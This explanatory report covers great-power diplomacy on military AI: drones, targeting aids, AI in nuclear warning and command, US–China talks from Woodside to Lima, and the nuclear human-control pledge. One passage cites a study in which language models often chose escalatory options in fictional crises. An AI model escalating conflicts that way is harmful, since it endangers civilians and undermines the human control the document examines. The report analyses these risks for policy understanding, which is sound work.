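# Great-power diplomacy on military AI: the talks, the pledges on nuclear use, and what they have achieved

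## Why rival militaries talk about AI

Great-power diplomacy on military AI is the set of talks, most of them begun since 2023, in which the United States, China, Russia and other states discuss how their armed forces may use artificial intelligence. Leaders raise the subject at summits, officials meet in bilateral dialogues, and larger groups of states negotiate codes of conduct, United Nations resolutions and a possible treaty. These governments are competing hard to field the same technology, but they still talk, largely because they fear accidents. If a computer in Moscow or Beijing misclassifies harmless signals as an American attack, the United States has as much to lose as anyone. The shared interest in avoiding accidents is strong for some uses of AI and weak for others, so it helps to consider each use separately.

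### Three military uses

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that steers itself does not meet this definition if a person chooses its target. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost its radio link and guided itself into what was probably a Russian tank, but its operator had already chosen the target, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026).

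On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators had directed it to the station, and its software then seems to have picked the object to hit, probably the propane tanks. This account comes from a New York Times investigation, summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, and is based on wreckage that included a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition. Whether the drone counts as autonomous depends on whether "the target" means the station or the specific object hit there. The treaty talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have to settle questions like this.

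The Russian V2U drone may be a clearer case of an autonomous weapon. Salon reports that Ukrainian analysts found no equipment for outside communication in examples recovered in late 2025. This suggests that no operator could have intervened after launch, but it doesn't show how the software behaved in flight. An earlier study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The study also explains why armies keep pursuing autonomy. Software that guides a drone through the last stretch of its flight raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, because the drone no longer needs a steady radio link or a very skilled pilot.

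Decision support is software that sorts information or proposes options for a human decision-maker. The prominent current example is the Maven Smart System, which the American firm Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to help analysts search drone footage. It now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, weighs the available weapons against a target and presents a commander with options (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that Maven generated more than 1,000 strike options on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, and that humans still pulled the trigger. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in those first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

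A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half. Many teams work in parallel, so this isn't the time anyone spent on a single target, but it helps explain the worry about how much attention humans give each one. Also on the first day, a strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) treats Minab as a case of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence, which would make poor checking at least as much of a danger as the software.

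Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, inform the leader and carry a launch order. There are few public examples of AI in these systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, and they name one modest current application, protecting the nuclear command networks against cyberattack.

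More ambitious systems may be coming. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would combine radar, satellite and intelligence data and display missile threats within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. The alerts should be able to feed "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). This is a request to industry, not a working system, and it does not mention nuclear command.

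However, nuclear and conventional forces share some systems. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) argues that, because of such overlaps, AI in conventional forces can raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI is used in nuclear weapons. If that's right, a pledge that covers only nuclear weapons addresses only part of the problem.

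### Strategic stability, and how AI could upset it

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to build up its arsenal for fear of a disarming attack. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, call the first part "crisis stability" and the second "arms race stability". Both depend on the ability to retaliate. A state that could absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back can wait to find out what is happening, but one that doubts this has a reason to fire while it still can. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to fire even sooner, which means a war could start even if neither side wants one.

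AI could start the spiral by cutting the time leaders have to decide. An intercontinental missile arrives in roughly half an hour, and before a leader can respond, sensors have to detect the launch, analysts have to judge whether it is real, and officers have to brief the leader. Su and colleagues grant that faster software on the defender's side could leave decision makers more time. But if a rival's software can find and strike targets in minutes, the defender has to decide faster, and may hand more of the work to machines or adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. The rival then faces an opponent who will fire on the basis of a sensor reading.

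How much this matters depends on how quickly a country can launch its missiles and how close its rivals are. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, while France, China and India would need longer, according to SIPRI. The US government claims that China may also be moving towards launch on warning. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That figure comes from one official on one side of the conflict, and the time was short mainly because the missile was supersonic and had little distance to cover. Su and colleagues conclude only that a state in that position has a strong incentive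 to automate its response, which seems sound.

False or misread warning is the danger with a historical precedent. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and signalled incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report it up the chain as an attack. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and that nobody starts a nuclear war with so few.

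SIPRI, like most people, tells the story as evidence for the value of human judgement. It is also evidence for better machinery, since the original failure was in the machinery and a better system might have caught it. Agahi suggests, for example, that software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or notice that a sensor's readings look like a fault. But such software would have lacked Petrov's reason for doubting the alarm, which was based on how Americans would plausibly behave rather than on the signal.

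AI would probably make it harder for an officer in Petrov's position to recognize a false alarm and act on that judgment. There have been few nuclear crises, so a machine-learning system would have little data to learn from. For any given quality of sensor, reducing false alarms increases the chance of missing a real attack, and a state that fears a surprise attack will tend to accept more false alarms. Users also tend to accept a system's output without scrutiny, which is known as automation bias. Petrov distrusted a new and crude system, but an officer with only a few minutes to decide would need much more nerve to overrule software that had been right for ten years.

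Software can also cause a misreading at a later stage, when it advises on what the warning means. Predicting a government's intentions is much harder than predicting a missile's path. SIPRI notes that the layout and phrasing of an output can push a leader towards an escalatory conclusion even if the software recommends nothing. It also cites a 2024 study in which language models, the technology behind chatbots, often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is weak evidence about current ones.

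Better sensing could also do damage by exposing nuclear forces that survive by hiding, such as submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land. If AI lets one state sift satellite images and sonar recordings well enough to track these forces, and that state also has precise conventional missiles to destroy them, its rival may build more missiles, spread them out, put them on higher alert or, in a bad enough crisis, use them first. The rival may react this way even if the sensing doesn't work, as long as it believes that it might.

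Planners in several countries seem to take the possibility seriously. Su and colleagues cite a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that argued for road-mobile missiles partly because AI and new sensors threaten American submarines. They also cite work at Tsinghua University in Beijing that described Chinese and Russian worries that mobile launchers could be tracked. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss future AI that could make submarines detectable throughout the oceans.

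SIPRI, however, expects the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, because an attacker would still have to destroy many hardened and scattered targets at once. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are more exposed. For now, the greater danger from better sensing is probably a slow build-up by states that fear a sudden disarming strike, rather than the strike itself. SIPRI thinks concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably already helping to drive China's nuclear expansion.

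### What a result obliges a state to do

Talks about these dangers can produce several kinds of document, which news reports often fail to distinguish. The weakest is a readout, a summary of a meeting published by one government. It isn't binding, and the other side's version may differ. But when two rivals publish nearly the same sentence, they probably negotiated the wording. The pledge of human control over nuclear use that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in November 2024 became public through readouts.

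Both governments agree to every word of a joint statement, so neither can later claim that the other misheard. A joint statement usually creates no legal duty, but calling a document one doesn't guarantee that. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because of their contents. Governments that don't want to be legally bound therefore write "affirm" or "intend" and avoid "shall".

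A political commitment is a public promise by states that is not legally binding. It may be part of a joint statement or a separate document that many states endorse. A government that breaks one risks embarrassment, and its rivals may follow suit, but it can't be taken to court. It can also withdraw immediately. Supporters counter that armed forces will accept in months a commitment they would resist for years as a treaty, and that it is useful to have some agreement in place early.

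UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. They do not legally require any state to change its weapons, even one that votes in favour, although the Assembly can request UN reports or convene meetings. The Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain each hold a veto there, so it seems unlikely to restrict the military AI of any of the five.

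A treaty binds only the states that formally consent to it, usually by ratifying it. A state that has signed but not ratified must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A binding treaty can also lack any means of checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlawed a whole class of weapons without providing for inspectors, and the Soviet Union ratified it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme.

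### Four levels of result

Legal weight is thus a poor guide to whether talks have achieved anything. Ranking results by their practical effect works better. The four levels, from lowest to highest, are a meeting, an agreed text, a working procedure, and changed military conduct.

Either side's readout is enough to show that a meeting took place. Meetings have some value because officials who have met know whom to call. An agreed text requires more, because both governments must accept published wording that each can quote to the other. A procedure exists when an officer can use a named office, a communication line or a notification schedule in an emergency without waiting for the next summit. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such a procedure, the Moscow–Washington hotline, through a short memorandum in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages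 travelled between the two capitals.

Conduct has changed when armed forces buy, deploy, train or plan differently than they otherwise would have. The 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is an encouraging precedent, since it gave captains rules for manoeuvring near each other and had the two navies meet regularly to review violations. Evidence of changed conduct will be harder to get with AI, because a rival cannot see a change to the software in a command post the way a crew can see another ship steer too close.

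AI had made little visible headway in American nuclear command by mid-2026, but it might have made just as little without the Lima pledge. Scharre and Depp point to the Pentagon's focus on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. That kind of restraint could end with the next budget, whatever the diplomats have agreed.

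## The first US–China talks, from Woodside to Lima (2023–2024)

American efforts to draw China into talks on military AI began with a proposal on nuclear weapons. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the White House would seek a global accord barring any AI program from authorising a nuclear strike without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In the same speech he offered Beijing talks on nuclear arms without preconditions. Over the next seventeen months the two governments held one official meeting on AI and one on nuclear arms, and their presidents met twice.

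### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. Days earlier, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post (*Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*) that the two leaders were about to promise a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. They cited two unnamed sources.

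The nuclear half of the story had some basis. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023) that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command. But a ban was unlikely. Bishop (2023) wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations* that even a pledge would shock him. He had heard that the two sides might agree on a working group, and that Beijing wanted to use it partly to complain about American technology controls. The meeting produced no pledge, and Beijing did go on to raise those complaints.

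The leaders agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, but they announced no ban. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the talks should address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among several areas of cooperation to promote, without mentioning risk or safety. Xi named AI, along with trade and climate change, as a field where the two countries had common interests. He also told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests.

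The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement to talk a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks were unclear. The two texts differed on the subject of the talks, which mattered later. Washington had agreed to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, while Beijing had agreed to discuss AI in general, which could include who was allowed to buy AI chips.

Neither government's text linked AI to weapons. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites a New York Times report that the two sides set up no formal discussions on AI in nuclear command, and that Sullivan would instead keep talking with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. The article argues that the Americans were too ambitious, since the two countries had apparently had few direct conversations about military AI. The United States had also already committed to human control over nuclear decisions, so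 it had little to offer in return for a Chinese promise.

The presidents made more progress that day on ordinary military contacts than on AI. They restored high-level communication between the armed forces, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings on safety at sea, and agreed that regional commanders would speak by telephone. They assigned AI to a separate, civilian channel, so the officers who might have to explain a malfunctioning drone to each other had no part in the AI talks.

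### Geneva, May 2024

The AI talks took six months to arrange and lasted one day, 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation, according to *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024). Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which administers export controls, also sent officials.

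Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to the Chinese readout translated by Geopolitechs. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

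American officials had told reporters that the delegates would discuss AI's roles in military and national security affairs, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). If they did, the talks were still "not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making", according to a Reuters report carried in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

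The Americans wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and state their concerns directly. They said in advance that they sought no particular deliverables, ruled out joint research and considered their technology protection policies "not up for negotiation". China's published agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left room for export controls, a grievance Xi had raised with Biden in person, but Washington had already refused to negotiate over them.

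The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026, citing four people who attended, that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese delegates treated worries about AI escaping human control as academic. They quickly turned to export controls, which they regarded as another attempt to hold China back. The "high hopes" seem slightly at odds with what American officials had told reporters just before the meeting, though governments often lower expectations in public while hoping for more.

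Sullivan gave the newspaper two explanations on the record. He said Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He said they were also less convinced than the Americans that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual work a person can, was the thing to plan for. China was concentrating on putting AI into factories and services, so losing control of a far more powerful system seemed a bit abstract to them.

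Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the indifference was real. He told the same newspaper that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China's lag is due more to a shortage of computing power than to strategy. If he's right, the Chinese delegates understood the warnings but had a reason to play them down, because a country that is behind and short of chips gains little from rules that slow the field. Sullivan and Remler could both be right, since a foreign ministry official and an engineer at a leading AI company may have seen the danger differently in 2024.

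China's account is more positive and gives more attention to risk. According to the Foreign Ministry's readout, the two sides exchanged views "in-depth, professionally, and constructively", and each described the dangers it saw in AI and its own measures to govern the technology. The Chinese delegates said that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair. They wanted the United Nations to lead in governing it, and said China would work with other countries, including the United States, on widely accepted standards. They also took what Geopolitechs translates as a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. Both delegations recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities.

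On this view, export controls on chips were part of the subject. A government that counts fairness among the aims of AI policy will object to rules that deny it the means to build AI, and it will be suspicious of safety proposals from the country that wrote those rules. The controls were also relevant to military AI. Nextgov reported that Washington had tightened them several times in the preceding eighteen months because it feared that China would adapt the technology for military use. They were arguably the main US response to Chinese military AI, but the United States had said it would not discuss them.

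According to Watson's statement, the Americans also raised a complaint about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but the statement gives no details of the misuse. Associated Press reporters Keaten and Chan, in *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, reported that complaint alongside Beijing's and saw tension behind the polite summaries. Chinese state media differed in their coverage. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* quoted observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for holding back cooperation, while Xu and Yang (2024), in China Daily's *Talks open window for cooperation*, presented the meeting as a forum where the two countries could learn from each other.

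Ryan Hass, a former American official who now directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He said that because of poor preparation, the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. The published agendas fit his account, but better preparation would probably have solved only part of the problem. The Americans excluded export controls from the talks as a matter of policy, and the Chinese would still have cared about them however well the meeting was planned.

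Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the Geneva meeting had no significant results, but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He doesn't list those areas, and neither government's readout does. Geneva counts only as a meeting because it produced no agreed text or procedure.

### The nuclear talks that China broke off

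Separate talks on nuclear arms control were already in trouble by then. On 6 November 2023, nine days before Woodside, Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, in Washington. It was the first such meeting in nearly five years, according to *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023).

Stewart's side wanted China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to discuss practical steps to reduce risk. The Pentagon estimated that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from about 500 in 2023. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists a much broader range of subjects, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, chemical and biological weapons, export control and outer space. It does not mention China's arsenal. A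 senior American official told Reuters the next day that he "wouldn't say we learned anything new" about the arsenal.

After Woodside, the White House named arms control among the areas for continued consultations, but the Chinese readout left it out. In January 2024 a White House official publicly urged Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing risk, according to AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

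On 17 July 2024, Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that China had decided to "hold off" on a new round of nuclear talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. He said China would talk again if Washington respected its "core interests". The State Department replied that tying the two issues together undermined strategic stability. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the sales that Washington had approved since the November meeting, including $375 million of military electronics, $300 million of spare parts for F-16 fighters and, in June, $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target.

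The sales clearly angered Beijing, but they don't explain why it suspended the nuclear talks in particular. Washington had approved the electronics in December and February, and China still attended the AI talks in Geneva in May. In August, a month after the suspension, Wang Yi told Sullivan that China was willing to hold a second round of talks on AI. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* (Kulacki, 2024) suggests that the disappointing results of earlier talks, official and unofficial, may also have influenced the decision. That seems plausible. China's arsenal is much smaller than the US arsenal and growing fast, so China has little to gain from describing it. China had less to lose by talking about AI, and it could use those talks to complain about US chip restrictions.

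### What the unofficial talks did

Scholars and retired officials from both countries had been discussing these subjects for years before their governments did. Diplomats call these unofficial meetings Track 2 and official talks Track 1. By Hass's count in 2026, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, so it would have begun about four years before Woodside.

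R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, says its main concern is that AI could lead the two countries into a war that neither intended. The participants have also found that both sides worry about terrorists and other groups using AI for hacking or biological weapons. Edelman argues that the format lets people look for overlap between the two countries' policies while the governments keep "total deniability". It also saves officials time, since few can spend a hundred hours on a dialogue or write a fifty-page study of one element of the problem.

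Another AI dialogue held its second meeting by video on 7 August 2024, three weeks after China suspended the nuclear talks. *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024), an account by the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), names Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, on the Chinese side. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the Americans. The account describes the discussion as "candid and in-depth", as such accounts usually do.

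People like Cui and Summers can get officials in their capitals to listen, but it's hard to show that any idea from these meetings became policy, because the deniability that lets participants speak freely also removes the paper trail. Edelman claims only that Track 2 can, at its best, supply better ideas than officials would otherwise have. Sullivan, who negotiated the one agreed text of the period, calls unofficial talks valuable and says they should continue, but he doesn't credit them with any part in that text. He thinks there is no substitute for governments talking directly.

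The experience with nuclear weapons is also a reason for modest expectations. Semi-official nuclear exchanges resumed while the official talks were stalled, and the Chinese academics told their American counterparts that China's nuclear policy had not changed and that Western estimates of its build-up were exaggerated. That was roughly the government's position. The Americans may have learned how firmly Beijing held it, but they didn't get a new proposal.

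Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings dialogue, argues that the main obstacles are political, because expert groups have already discussed many of the technical questions about misuse of AI (Xiao 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, first published in Foreign Policy). She also warns that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some have reason to fear that meeting could cause them trouble with future travel or with their institutions. If she is right, the unofficial channel is weakest when relations are bad, which is when the governments most need it.

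### The bargaining before Lima

Sullivan says the one-sentence pledge on nuclear use that Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 took more than a year to negotiate. The negotiations must therefore have been under way by the time the two presidents met in Woodside. The presidents created no forum for the subject there, and the Geneva talks apparently didn't cover it, so Sullivan and Wang probably did much of the negotiating.

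This was surprisingly difficult, given that hardly anyone argues for letting software launch nuclear weapons. Sullivan writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", and he gives two reasons. Chinese officials routinely distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a deal with Washington would put China visibly at odds with its partner.

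In September 2024, two months before Lima, about 60 of the 100 countries at a conference in South Korea adopted a text that included human control over nuclear use, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The White House had already disclosed that China was refusing to make such a commitment. Chhabra said that summer that autonomous systems shouldn't get near a launch decision and that "all countries around the world should sign up to that".

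It is less clear why Xi then agreed, and Sullivan doesn't say. One possible explanation is the timing. Donald Trump had just won the American election, and Shen Dingli, a scholar in Shanghai, told Reuters that China wanted to ease tensions before he took office. A friendly last meeting with Biden served that purpose, and agreeing to the sentence was an easy way to contribute to it. The form of the agreement may also have helped, because in Lima Xi could speak as one of two equal leaders, whereas in South Korea China would have been adding its name to a text that many American allies had already accepted.

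Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* supports the view that China gave up little by agreeing to the sentence. It argues that neither country made its own policy conditional on the other's, and that the negotiations were about the timing and context of the announcement. This is compatible with Sullivan's account, since more than a year of bargaining over whether to say something in public need not have involved bargaining over what either country's missile forces would do. Sullivan's account of the negotiation is the most detailed, but he has an obvious interest in presenting the result as hard-won.

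Jake Sullivan told reporters that day that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He later called it "a breaking of the seal" and proof that Washington and Beijing could do something together on AI. The official Chinese summary made the same point about human control, but China's Foreign Ministry did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

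### Why no second AI meeting followed

Trump's return is the usual explanation for the lack of talks in 2025, and Sullivan's account supports it. During the transition, Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that they had a much more laissez-faire view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested". In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that many American policymakers think whoever builds the most advanced AI first will win everything, so they see talks that might slow the United States as a way to lose.

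But the talks had stalled before Trump took office. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, he and Wang agreed to hold a second round only "at an appropriate time", China Daily reported, and none took place in the roughly five months Biden had left. Neither side had much reason to hurry after Geneva, where the Chinese had dismissed the Americans' main concern and learned that their own was not negotiable. The contacts that did produce a result went through Sullivan, who left office in January 2025.

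Xi had told Biden in Lima that China was ready to maintain communication with the new administration. Xiao, writing in August 2026, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official conversation about AI. She says that Beijing has consistently asked for technical engagement instead of politicised discussion. The four people who spoke to the Los Angeles Times remember Geneva differently. She also concedes that Beijing had still not published a clear agenda for renewed talks, which left Washington to propose most of the topics.

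She reasonably advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but neither government showed much sign of giving up such measures. In the autumn of 2025 China imposed what Sullivan calls "extreme" export controls of its own, on the rare earths used in chips and other parts of AI systems. Officials began to explore a new channel only in the spring of 2026, after Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. This danger was far more concrete than the ones the Americans had described in Geneva.

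## The pledge of human control over nuclear use, and what it leaves open

Washington and Beijing each published a version of the one-sentence pledge that Biden and Xi made in Lima. In the White House readout, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English readout, has the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The matching wording shows that the two governments agreed on the text, but many accounts describe the pledge as much broader than it is.

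### What the sentence covers

"Affirmed" and "stressed" are weaker than "will", because a leader who affirms a need hasn't committed to meeting it. "Maintain" implies that people in both countries already control the decision, so neither military had to change anything.

Neither government defined "human control". The Pentagon defined a related phrase, "in the loop", in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). A person is "in the loop" if the weapon can attack only targets that person has selected and authorised. A person "on the loop" can stop an automatic action but does not have to approve it. A president who orders a launch clearly controls the decision. Read generously, the Lima sentence also counts an officer who has two minutes to cancel a launch that software has already ordered as being in control. It also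 doesn't specify which human must be in control, so a leader could hand the decision to a general.

The phrase "the decision to use" narrows the pledge most. Putting missiles on alert or sending mobile launchers out of their bases can badly alarm a rival in a crisis, but neither is a decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge also does not cover conventional missiles or cyberattacks aimed at the other side's nuclear forces.

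The nuclear sentence does not mention AI in either English version, although the sentences around it do. The pledge therefore extends beyond AI to any automatic launch system, including one built from 1980s electronics. The Chinese-language text, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, ties the pledge more closely to AI by placing it at the end of a long sentence on AI governance. The Chinese grammar is slightly ambiguous, because the clause could mean keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, or keeping to a decision that humans control their use. The ministry's English version uses the first meaning, as does the American version.

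According to the White House readout, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Neither Chinese version includes this. Xi may well have said something similar, but American diplomats can't quote it to Beijing as a Chinese position.

News reports have often overstated the pledge. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2026 that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. heise online's *USA and China* reported an agreement not to give AI control over nuclear weapons systems, which is closer but still wrong, because the pledge covers only the decision to use the weapons. Nuclear command and control starts with sensors, and the Nautilus Institute's *The Need for an International Law Informed Code of Conduct* also includes advance planning and maintenance. The Lima pledge permits software that spots missile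 launches and the defence against hackers that Scharre and Depp identified as a current American use of AI, but a ban on AI throughout command and control would rule out both.

Such a ban would also need a shared definition, which the two governments lack. As Su and colleagues point out, the term in China refers mainly to software and applications for the technical systems of command, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for following events, planning, making decisions and directing forces.

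### How other texts compare

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France went further in August 2022, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The three countries promised human control over actions that inform a nuclear decision, such as warning and assessment, as well as those that carry it out.

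The table gives the main wordings, as quoted by the Arms Control Association and, for Lima, in the two readouts.

| Text | Key wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National policy |
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
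| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
| Seoul *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | Same formula as the three-power paper, introduced as "especially crucial" | Political commitment |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Matching readouts |
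| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use requires "positive human actions" | Statement of policy in law |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | National policy |

The American Political Declaration, a voluntary code on military AI, reportedly included a similar sentence on nuclear weapons when it first appeared in February 2023 but no longer did when it was revised that November.

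The Western formula depends on the word "critical", but no government has published a list that would settle which actions count. If software filters ten thousand satellite images and passes three to an analyst, for example, the filtering may well be critical to what the president later hears. Su and colleagues found in 2025 that states with and without nuclear weapons had yet to specify which actions humans must control. Britain is franker than most. Its strategy promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which assumes that AI may well be used in them.

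American policy differs between the executive branch and Congress. Section 1638, as quoted, protects human action in carrying out the president's decision but not in informing it. If the Pentagon automated its warning analysis, it would contradict the 2022 posture review but not the principle in Section 1638. The statute also uses "should" rather than "must". The Trump administration's report of May 2026 restored "informing" but dropped the phrase "all actions critical to". The 2022 wording called for a person in each critical action, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording. The drafters may simply have wanted a shorter sentence, and the Arms Control Association reads it as a reaffirmation.

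Unlike the Seoul text, which China declined to adopt, the Lima sentence does not mention informing or executing decisions on nuclear use. That omission is the most obvious difference in substance between the two, and it may have been one of the concessions needed to get China's agreement.

### What Russia and China have said of their own systems

In October 2025, Su and colleagues still could find no clear official Russian position on AI and nuclear weapons. Russia then addressed the subject in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, claiming that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the top military and political leadership (the Arms Control Association quotes an unofficial machine translation). This statement covers more than the Lima sentence but is less strict, because a "decisive role" for people still allows machines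 a large one. Russia also describes only its current practice, without promising to continue it.

Russia has also resisted tighter language. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them clearly. The objection has some merit, but Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", is no clearer.

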